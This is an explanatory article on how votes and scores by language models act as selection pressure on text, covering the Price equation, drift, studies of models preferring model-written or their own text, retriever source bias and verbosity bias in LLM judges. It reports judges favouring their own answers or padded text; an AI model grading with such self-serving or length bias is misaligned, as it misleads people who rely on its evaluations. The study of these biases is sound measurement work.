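# Selection pressure when language models vote on other models' content

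## How votes by language models become selection pressure

An AI agent on a discussion forum writes a post about a bug it has fixed. Other agents read the post, and some upvote it. The forum software sorts the front page by votes, so agents that visit later see the most upvoted posts first, and many then write their own posts. Other agents vote on those posts too. The cycle can run without a person choosing anything, as it can on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

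A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can read, post and vote without a person directing each step. Feed ranking is the rule that orders posts on a page by votes, date or a mixture of the two. Developers also use models as graders outside forums. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. A model vote is any choice, score or upvote by which a language model raises one text over another, so an agent's upvote and a judge's 8 out of 10 are both model votes.

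Votes by language models affect more than the ranking of posts when there is a feedback loop. In this loop, votes decide what later voters and writers see, which shapes how they vote and write. The voters' tastes then act as selection pressure on writing. If voting agents like long posts, long posts get more readers, some of those readers imitate them, and the forum fills with long posts, whether or not the extra length is useful. But a forum can also fill with long posts for reasons unrelated to votes, and much of the difficulty in this subject is telling these causes apart.

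### Selection, transmission change and drift

Selection is change in a population of texts that happens because agents copy some kinds of text more than others, sites show them more, or developers train on them more. Votes can cause selection. Transmission change happens when someone rewrites or imitates a text and the new version differs in a consistent direction, regardless of the original's votes. Drift is change due to chance.

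Transmission change can be large in language models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, then passed the output to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, for a chain of fifty steps. Each text had exactly one descendant, so selection could not act. Even so, later texts often differed significantly in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length from the texts after a single rewriting. Open instructions such as "take inspiration from this text" pulled the chains towards a common end point more strongly than "rephrase this without changing the meaning". This is a little worrying for anyone who studies forums, because an agent that reads a feed and then posts is much closer to taking inspiration than to rephrasing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had a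 model repeatedly revise abstracts under one fixed prompt. The edits shrank quickly with each revision as the text approached a stable region that the model preferred.

Drift is easiest to see in rare words. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a body of text that a model repeatedly replaces with its own output. If each new batch contains M independently drawn words, the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from it is (1 − p)ᴹ. For a word that occurs once in 100,000 words, and a batch of 100,000 words, that is about 37% in one round, and a model that gives no probability to words it has not seen can never bring the word back. Riis ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle with a very simple model that picks each word by looking at the two before it. After twelve full replacements, 47% of the original vocabulary and 21% of the distinct three-word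 sequences were left. When the model replaced only a quarter of the text each time, 86% of the vocabulary survived. Modern language models are not word-counting tables, so these percentages don't carry over to them, but the sampling problem does.

Chance can also decide which of the surviving options wins. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had copies of GPT-4o settle on a name for an object, Dog or Cat, by hearing one another's choices. With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, the model's slight bias towards Cat made Cat win every time. Tanaka's approximate formula for the chance that the favoured name wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)), where N is the number of agents, m the number of names in each message, h the strength of the bias and α how far a listener moves towards what it hears. With m = 1, h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the favoured name wins 54%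 of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. Agreement in a small group is therefore poor evidence of a shared preference, and a preference that looks negligible in a small test may decide the outcome in a large population.

### The arithmetic of votes

Suppose that agents copy posts in proportion to the votes each post gets. Then for any kind of post:

next share = present share × votes per post ÷ average votes per post

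The share is the fraction of all posts that are of a given kind. Votes per post is the average for that kind, and the divisor is the average for all posts on the forum. A kind's share grows when its average is above the forum's and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose half the posts on a forum are plain, at 100 words, and half are padded to 150 words without adding any content. Plain posts receive 2 votes on average and padded posts 3, so the forum average is 2.5. If posts are copied in proportion to their votes, the padded share after one round is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, or 60%. The ratio of padded to plain posts grows by half each round, so the padded share reaches about 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. This can happen even if no voter strongly prefers padding, because an average lead of one vote per post is enough.

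The update rule follows kinds of post. To follow a measured trait such as length, and to keep selection separate from transmission change, biologists use an equation due to George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in middle life:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The symbols, fitted to the forum, are these:

- z is the trait, here the length of a post in words. z̄ is its average over all posts, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
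- w is fitness, the relative number of copies a post leaves. Here it equals the post's votes, because agents copy in proportion to votes. w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of votes and length: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when longer posts get more votes.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference in length between a post and the copies of it.
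- E(w Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all the posts, so that a post with many copies counts for more.

Frank (2012) derives this in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The new average length is the sum of new shares times new lengths, and the old average is the sum of old shares times old lengths. Subtracting the old average from the new, then adding and subtracting the sum of new shares times *old* lengths, splits the difference into two parts. The part containing only changes in shares is selection, and it becomes the covariance term. The other part contains only changes in length between posts and their copies, and Frank stresses that it includes every effect other than selection.

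For the forum, the average of votes times length is (2 × 100 + 3 × 150) ÷ 2 = 325, and the average votes times the average length is 2.5 × 125 = 312.5. The covariance is the difference, 12.5, and dividing it by the average votes, 2.5, gives a selection term of 5 words. This matches a direct count, in which 40% of posts have 100 words and 60% have 150, so the mean rises from 125 to 130. If every copy, plain or padded, loses 3 words when an agent rewrites it, the transmission term is −3, the selection term is still +5, and the mean rises by only 2 words, to 127.

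If voters keep giving padded posts (and their slightly shortened descendants) three votes to the plain posts' two, the later rounds go like this:

| Round | Padded share | Mean length if copies are exact | Mean length if each copy loses 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 60% | 130 | 127 |
| 4 | 84% | 141.8 | 129.8 |
| 5 | 88% | 144.2 | 129.2 |
| 10 | 98% | 149.1 | 119.1 |

In the last column, the mean length peaks after four rounds and then falls. By round ten the average post is shorter than at the start, although padded posts beat plain ones in every round and now make up nearly the whole forum. Selection weakens as fewer plain posts remain to be displaced, while rewriting still removes 3 words each round. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats selection and transmission as opposing forces of this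 sort, which balance when their sum is zero. Someone who plotted only the average length would wrongly conclude that the voters stopped preferring long posts around round five.

### Why a trend is not proof of selection

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) concludes from three simulations that we cannot tell from a cultural trend alone what force produced it, even if the trend is strong and looks useful. In each simulation, 1,000 singers per generation learned songs from five members of the previous generation, over 20 generations. In the first, learners sought out singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but forgot much of what they heard. The songs became steadily simpler in all three, and the curves look almost identical. The problem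 is not limited to simple models. Jansson (2026) recounts in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that schools of thought about human culture divide over whether to put selection or biased transformation at the centre.

With language models, at least, there is a practical remedy, which is to run the same process without selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this for computer programs that a model rewrites repeatedly, so any trend that remains must come from the rewriting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) does it for agents' instructions. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did arithmetic for 25 rounds, each with a different system prompt (the standing instructions an agent gets before its task). In one market, wrong answers cost money, bankrupt agents were removed, and the model wrote new prompts by varying those of the most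 profitable survivors. Across ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Selection may not account for all of the market's rise in accuracy to 94%. In the control condition, where two agents left at random each round and the parents of their replacements were also random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, so it may be noise, or the model may tend to write more careful instructions whenever someone asks it for a variation. Only the gap between 94% and 67% can be attributed to selection with some confidence. The agents in the market also wrote more, with output rising from 312 to 443 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, but the gap between 443 and the control's 383 was too small to attribute to selection.

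Another of their markets charged for every token, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Output halved, and accuracy fell to 10% because this model's shorter answers are more often wrong. Votes could easily have similar side effects. If voters favour length, then tone, hedging or factual density may also shift because they correlate with length in the models' writing.

In Pilgrim and colleagues' study, every new prompt had exactly one known parent. On a live forum, an agent that reads thirty posts and then writes its own has thirty possible parents, plus its training data. The Price equation allows for fractions of a parent, but someone has to assign the fractions, and Nettle doubts that the idea of descent is much use when influence comes from so many sources. Forums also record votes but not copying, so treating votes as fitness, as the worked example does, means assuming that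 agents copy what they upvote, or at least what others upvoted. If agents ignored the top posts when writing, even a strong preference among voters would change only the order of posts on the page.

Luck must also be separated from selection. If voters with no preference between five plain and five padded posts happen to give the padded posts 13 votes and the plain ones 12, the covariance is positive and the padded share rises to 52%. This change is drift, but it appears in the selection term. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes a fix, which is to replace the votes a post received with its expected votes, averaged over possible outcomes. In practice, this requires repeated runs or a great many voters, and the voters must not all be near-copies of one another. That problem is worse in panels of models that score each other's work.

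Critics of the Price equation call it a tautology, and Frank agrees. The equation divides a change exactly into parts, but it doesn't predict the next round. The ten-round figures above needed the extra assumption that padded posts keep winning three votes to two, which may not hold. Voters could favor padding less once every post is padded, or, where models can see earlier votes, they could vote for whatever is already ahead and widen the gap.

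### Where votes act

Votes can affect what readers see. If the feed puts upvoted posts on top, readers' attention shifts at once, before anybody writes differently. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe ranking algorithms as cultural gatekeepers and warn of loops that reinforce the same traits. This shift in attention is also the easiest effect to undo, because sorting the page by date removes the advantage, at least for posts that nobody has imitated yet.

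Votes can also affect what agents imitate, without changing their underlying models. This influence lasts only while the popular posts, or notes about them, remain in the text that an agent reads before writing. Agents also rewrite whatever they imitate, which adds transmission change to selection, and an observer sees only the sum of the two.

A developer can also use votes to choose which texts a model learns from. Whatever the votes rewarded then becomes part of the model wherever people use it, including places with no votes or feed. Riis proves a version of this for an idealised learner. Trained on a published record, the learner picks up the pattern of next words in the filtered record as closely as its design allows, without access to what the filter removed.

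Whether filtering for training does harm depends on the filter. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) retrained LLaMA-2 on its own output for ten generations. From five different random starts, the language drifted to a similar state, with more regular word forms and less varied sentence construction. The change per generation decayed at a rate of about 0.18, which would put the loop 95% of the way to its end point by generation 17. With a quality filter the rate was about 0.09, which would delay that point to around generation 33, so the filter slowed the effect of the model's own bias but didn't stop it. In a related theoretical result, Riis finds that if agents publish whatever they generate, the record becomes simpler until a model with a short memory could have written it. If publication instead rewards quality, correctness or novelty by a standard that such a model cannot meet,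 richer structure survives indefinitely.

The effect of model votes depends on what they select for. Code and mathematical proofs can be checked independently, for example by running a program's tests. In open-ended prose, Riis suspects that filtering may just strengthen existing preferences. If a language model's vote mostly favors text that resembles what language models already write, votes would filter out very little. Votes could improve writing if they favor accuracy or usefulness that the writers don't reliably produce.

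That is an empirical matter, and the same three questions apply in a two-way comparison, a review panel or a live network. Which traits do the votes reward, once correlated traits have been separated? How does later writing change because of the votes, beyond any change that would have happened without them? And how does the outcome compare with a measure of quality that is independent of the voters, such as a fact check, a test suite or the judgment of human readers? The last question is necessary because the extra 50 words in the padded posts were padding only by stipulation. If they had contained the evidence for the post's claim, the votes, the shares and both terms of the Price equation would have been exactly the same, but the forum would have been getting better.

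## Do models prefer text written by models, or by themselves?

The simplest model vote is a choice between two texts, with no feed and no other voters to follow. A language model may keep choosing model-written text over human-written text because it is better, but there are at least two other possible reasons. One is shared taste, a preference that different models have in common, whichever model wrote the text. The other is self-preference, where a model favours its own text more than other models' preference for that text would predict. An experiment with a single model can't distinguish the two, because the model's own text is also model-written.

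### Choosing between a person's text and a model's

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices of this kind about 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item came with a human description: the shop's listing, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models, all released in 2024 or earlier, each wrote another description of the same item, and the same five then made the choices: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

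The prompts asked about the item described, not the prose. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the product prompt, which asks "what do you recommend choosing?" and adds that the client can take only one. The other prompts asked which paper belonged in a literature review and which film to buy. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so a chooser that ignored the writing should pick each about half the time.

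The researchers also tried to keep the facts the same in the human and model versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the title. For papers, the writing model saw the full text without its abstract and had to match the human abstract's length, because otherwise its abstracts were two to three times as long. The control was weakest for films, because the writing models got only a title and a year and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

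Every pair appeared in both orders to limit position bias, the tendency to choose a text because of its place in the list. Swapping the order prevents this bias from creating an apparent preference for model text, but the bias can still hide a real one. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20% of cases, picks the model text 90% of the time. Overall, it picks the model text only 58% of the time.

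The models' descriptions may simply have been better. As a check, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The model-written descriptions they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

| Items | Writer | People who chose the model's text | Models that chose it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
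| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on what real signs of quality could explain. This is debatable, because a model might detect something useful that people miss, and they concede in the 2024 version that the models could be "superhuman" shoppers. But for products, people tended to prefer the human listing, so the models would have to be detecting a sign of quality that people either ignore or take as a sign of low quality. That seems unlikely to account for a gap of 53 points.

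The smaller gaps are less secure. The human choices came from only six research assistants, who were not real shoppers. They could also answer that they had no preference, and the 2024 version counted those answers in the total but dropped the models' invalid answers. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, people chose the model's product description in 94 of 322 cases (29%), or 34% of the cases in which they stated a preference. Excluding the no-preference answers also raises the 2024 human figures for papers by about six or seven points. If the published percentages include such answers, excluding them would remove much of the 11-point gap. So there is strong evidence that these models liked model-written product descriptions more than people did, moderate evidence for abstracts, and little for films.

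### Separating self-preference from shared taste

The same five models did the writing and the choosing, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five table, with each model's choices about its own text on the diagonal. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three tables from the 21,828 valid choices in the study's public records and used them to test for self-preference.

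A model may pick its own text more often than another model's without showing self-preference, because other models may like that text more too. Suppose model A picks its own text over a human's 80% of the time and model B's text over a human's 70% of the time, while B picks A's text 70% of the time and its own 60%. Both models pick A's text ten points more often than B's, and A picks model text ten points more often than B does. On average, the models pick their own text 70% of the time and each other's text 70% of the time, so this example shows no self-preference.

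Żatuchin's model does the same subtraction for five writers and five choosers:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the share of choices in which chooser j took writer i's text over the human one, and μ is the overall level. The term aᵢ measures how much writer i's text appeals to all choosers, and bⱼ measures how readily chooser j takes text from any model. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. The remainder is eᵢⱼ. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the twenty others. For products, these averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of +0.013.

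Żatuchin used a permutation test to judge whether a premium could be due to chance. There are 120 ways to match five choosers to five writers, and only one pairs each model with itself. If models treat their own text like any other, the true matching should look like the rest. On products, 29 of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large as the real one (p = 0.24). The premium was −0.010 for abstracts (p = 0.74) and +0.054 for films (p = 0.07). The pooled premium for all three was +0.019 (p = 0.14, 95% interval −0.008 to 0.046). In only 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and item type did the writer's own model choose its text more often than the other models did, and chance alone would give about 3.

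In simulations, the test had a 97% chance of detecting a true pooled premium of 0.05, and the smallest premium it would detect 80% of the time was 0.034. The null result therefore makes a self-preference of five percentage points unlikely in these models, but it can't rule out one of two or three points. By comparison, all five choosers picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

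Treating all 21,828 choices as independent gives the opposite answer, a highly significant pooled self-preference (z = 3.9). But choices in the same cell shift together. GPT-3.5, for instance, chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs with the same pair of prompts. Collecting more choices per cell does little to fix this. Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 choices per cell would do about as well as five models with 3,000.

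Position bias can also make a model seem to prefer other models' text to its own. Llama chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, 20 points less than its average for other models' descriptions. But it chose by position on 72% of the items with its own text, compared with 26% of the items with other models' text. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time, two points more than for other models' text.

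Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says that whether models share one taste or have different tastes matters to that business. However, the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

### What each preference does to a voting population

The reason a model likes a text may not matter much for a single choice, but it matters when many models vote, because different models' preferences for their own writing partly cancel out and the tastes they share don't.

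Suppose half the posts on a forum come from model A and half from model B, and agents copy posts in proportion to their votes. Voters upvote 30% of the posts they read by their own model and 20% of those by the other model. If A runs 60% of the voters, A's posts get upvotes from 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26% of their readers, and B's posts from 24%. The share of A's posts rises to 52% after one round and 69% after ten. If A and B each run half the voters, both get upvotes from 25% of readers and their shares of posts stay equal, although every voter is as biased as before. A's lead in upvote rate is the self-preference gap times the difference between the two voter shares, here 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

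If all voters instead share the same taste, upvoting 30% of posts in some style and 20% of the rest, the style's lead in upvote rate is the full 0.10 whatever the mix of voters. A post in that style gets, on average, three votes for every two that another post gets, as the padded posts did, and the style grows from half the forum to 98% of it in ten rounds. Any author who wants votes, whatever the model, has a reason to write in that style.

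Self-preference thus favours whichever model has the most voters. This advantage could grow if people who run agents switch to the model whose posts do best, since that would give it more voters. But what spreads on a forum is often a style rather than a particular model. If a model upvotes its own text only because the style is familiar, an agent running on another model could win those votes by imitating that style. Self-preference would then also pull everyone towards the majority model's style.

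Żatuchin argues that people who write for AI search engines can use one text for all of them if the engines share the same preferences, but if each engine prefers its own writing, text tailored to one will do worse with the others. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which 79% to 84% of the rules that predicted which web pages an engine would favour were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude.

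### When a model's own answer may simply be better

Research on self-preference predates the product experiment and at first seems to contradict Żatuchin's result. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked three models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognise them. According to Żatuchin, two later studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, so recognition probably doesn't explain self-preference in general.

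The early measurements also confound bias with quality, because a strong model that grades its own answers above a weak model's may be right. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ converts any number into a probability. A high win rate can come from either δ or b, so they subtract a reference win rate, σ(δ), which they estimate by pooling the verdicts of three other models.

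Subtracting the reference rate can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's only 50.0% of the time. But the reference rate was 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. Smaller Qwen models favored their own answers more, exceeding the reference rate by 41.7 points at half a billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion.

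The reference judges are also language models, so a taste that all models share counts as quality here. This is acceptable for measuring self-preference, which is defined as how much more a model likes its own text than other models do. It doesn't show that the answers were good. Human annotators agreed with the reference on 74 of 100 comparisons. Żatuchin cites one study of tasks with checkable answers, which found that most of strong judges' self-preference was warranted because their answers were correct.

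*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confound in another way, by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similarly capable model. A model's votes tend to be erratic anyway on questions it gets wrong, and the comparison allows for that. According to Żatuchin, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained after this comparison.

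*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched answers on quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and each model then judged pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Bias was measured as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, at 19% against 42%.

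A score near zero in that list doesn't always mean the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders 0.7% of the time, and a designated answer it hadn't written equally rarely, because it almost never made the same choice in both orders. The baseline corrects for position habits, but if many judges prefer LongCat's writing style, LongCat's score will rise even without self-preference, unless the two scoring models have already given such answers higher scores.

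Raw scores from newer judges are just as mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than others' work, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Żatuchin reports that the self-preference vanished on three of the four things graded after controlling for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge.

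The strongest recent evidence for self-preference comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. On average, models ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank it got from the other seven (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models did this, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest.

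Averaged over the models, this is the same contrast as Żatuchin's γ, but with ranks instead of choices. Moving up one place means beating one more of seven competitors, so a gain of 1.22 places raises the head-to-head win rate by about 17 percentage points, compared with Żatuchin's upper bound of about 4. Both results may well be correct, since the models in the medical study are roughly two years newer and their answers competed with one another rather than with a person's text.

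The texts also differ in content. Two descriptions of a kettle can contain the same facts, but two answers to a clinical question may recommend different treatments, and a model that believes one treatment is best will recommend it and rank that answer highly. Żatuchin raises this problem about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. The own-model premium was +0.148, but each model's own passage also restated what the model already believed. Ansari and colleagues' result could be mostly models agreeing with the content of their own answers. If so, models on a forum would still vote for posts written by the same model, but changing a post's style would do little to win those votes.

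When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places, so seeing its own name on an answer doesn't seem to be why a model prefers it. Self-preference was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients (0.53 to 0.62 places) as for single questions.

Related models may also favour one another. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, judges never scored their own output, but Żatuchin reports that they still gave models from their own family a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The only such pair in Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed no lift, though one pair is weak evidence. If family preference is common, its effect on a forum depends on how many voters run on any model from the same developer.

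Both preferences may affect hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a self-preference of 68% to 88% when models screened résumés, according to its abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The bias was especially large against résumés written by people. A model would also prefer its own résumé to a person's if models shared a taste for model-written text, so only the comparison with other models' résumés bears on self-preference.

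Several remedies reduce self-preference, but none removes it. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the excess self-preference from 18.7 points to 7.2 for a small Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a large one. Style therefore accounts for much of the effect. Training two models on the same conversations also reduced self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which may average out self-preferences but would not remove a preference that all the judges share.

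The newer experiments, by Yang and colleagues and by Ansari and colleagues, compared models' answers only with other models' answers, so they cannot show whether current models still prefer model text to human text. But Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones, apparently more because of the answers' length and language than because the judges could tell who wrote them.

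### Familiar text and search engines

Familiarity might explain both preferences. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Text that a model wrote usually has low perplexity for that model, and fairly low perplexity for others trained on similar data. If models vote for familiar text, they will favor model-written text in general, and perhaps their own slightly more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever had written it, which, according to Żatuchin, makes self-preference a special case of familiarity.

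Researchers have examined this explanation most closely in search. Several studies found that retrievers, models that score documents for relevance to a query, ranked model-written passages above human passages with the same meaning. This effect is called source bias. In *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 rewrote passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Lower temperatures produced less surprising (lower-perplexity) text, which the retriever ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections.

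Small changes in meaning could still have produced the correlation, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity from the difference between human and rewritten passages. Of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, 16 showed the expected negative effect, 10 of them with statistical significance. This method assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, which is a strong assumption because a rewritten passage may also be plainer or better organised.

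Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that the bias depends on how developers train the retriever. They mixed human passages with Llama 2 rewrites and recorded how often the right passage came first in each version. These are the results for one retriever, Contriever, on questions that people had typed into a search engine:

| Further training | Human version first | Model version first |
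|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a large general search collection | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection as the test | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The other retrievers varied more, but training on MS MARCO left a preference for model text in seven of eight tests, and so did training on rewrites. The MS MARCO result is rather odd, because its passages predate modern AI writing tools. Xion and Nejdl can't explain why some human text creates the bias and other human text reverses it.

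They also tested perplexity directly, using each retriever's representation to decide which version of a passage was less surprising. If perplexity drove the ranking, the less surprising version should usually score higher. On a collection of scientific claims, it scored higher 42% of the time with Contriever and 46% after Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, compared with 50% expected by chance. Perplexity is not a general explanation, and neural networks do not all prefer model-written text regardless of training. Familiarity may still matter for LLM judges, which are much larger than these retrievers and choose differently.

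An LLM judge may not show this preference if its question is narrow enough. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade the relevance of 4,000 passages on a four-point scale, both in their original human version and as rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades. The study tested only one judge and one rewriter, both from a model generation that is now old. The result is consistent with the product experiment if the form of the vote matters, because a relevance grade leaves less room for taste in prose than a forced choice between two descriptions of the same product. An upvote, which usually comes with no criterion, is probably closer to the forced choice.

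Balog and colleagues did find another large bias, towards search rankings produced by language models. They compared these rankings with an ideal one built from human judgments of the same results. On the 2019 test set, human assessors' grades gave the ideal ranking a score of 0.892 out of 1 and the best model's ranking 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and the model's 0.947. Both rankings contained human-written passages, so Gemini was not rewarding model prose. Its grades agreed with other models' rankings about which passages were relevant, even where people disagreed. A shared preference like this could favour certain posts on a forum, whoever wrote them.

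## How models vote on length, ornate style and novelty

The worked example assumed that padded posts win three votes for every two that plain posts win. Whether language models vote like that depends on their verbosity bias, a preference for longer text when the added length adds no content. Many long answers are long because they contain more content, which makes this bias hard to measure.

### Padded and truncated answers

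In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges on two kinds of answer pairs designed to separate length from content. For the 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and then a longer version, averaging 178, meant to elaborate on it without adding facts. Each of the 25 truncated pairs contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence about 40% of the way through. Each judge was given the question and both answers, and replied A, B or tie.

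A judge that favors only length will pick the full answer over the truncated one and the padded answer over the unpadded one. A judge that evaluates content will also pick the full answer over the truncated one, but should call the padded pairs ties or lean towards the shorter answer. Picking the full answer is therefore no evidence against verbosity bias, and only rules out a judge that responds to neither length nor content.

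Soumik's score for the padded pairs is the share in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so +1 means always longer and −1 always shorter. Scoring by position would have gone wrong here. The longer answer stood first in only 34 of the 50 pairs, because Flash's "expansion" sometimes came out shorter than the original. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have picked the first answer 34 times and the second 16 times, and a score based on position would have been (34 − 16) ÷ 50 = +0.36 instead of +1. (One of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges prefer concise answers, contradicts its own figures by actual length.)

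| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step reasoning | Padded pairs, combined prompt | Chose full answer over truncated, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

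The combined prompt included instructions to reason step by step and give marks on five criteria. Soumik ran it in both presentation orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed.

Soumik concludes that the judges split into two groups: Llama and the Gemini models reward length whatever the content, while Claude and GPT-4o penalise filler. The evidence for a length preference is fairly strong for Llama and Gemini Pro, which chose the longer answer in 22 and 20 more pairs than the shorter one. The evidence that Claude penalises filler is much weaker, because its margin was six pairs out of 50, which could be chance unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. GPT-4o's margin was two pairs.

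The split also disappears when the prompt changes. With the combined prompt, all five judges leaned towards the longer answer, and GPT-4o did so almost as soon as it had to reason step by step. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on a separate set of 400 ordinary comparisons, so a judge can agree with people more often while also preferring padded answers more often.

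I would not lean heavily on any single number in the table, and there are a few reasons for caution about all of them.

Flash wrote all the padding, and other writers pad differently. In the 16 pairs where the expansion came out short, the longer answer may not be the padded one. Elaboration without new facts can help a reader. Soumik's human annotators looked at formatting, not length. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are well behind current models.

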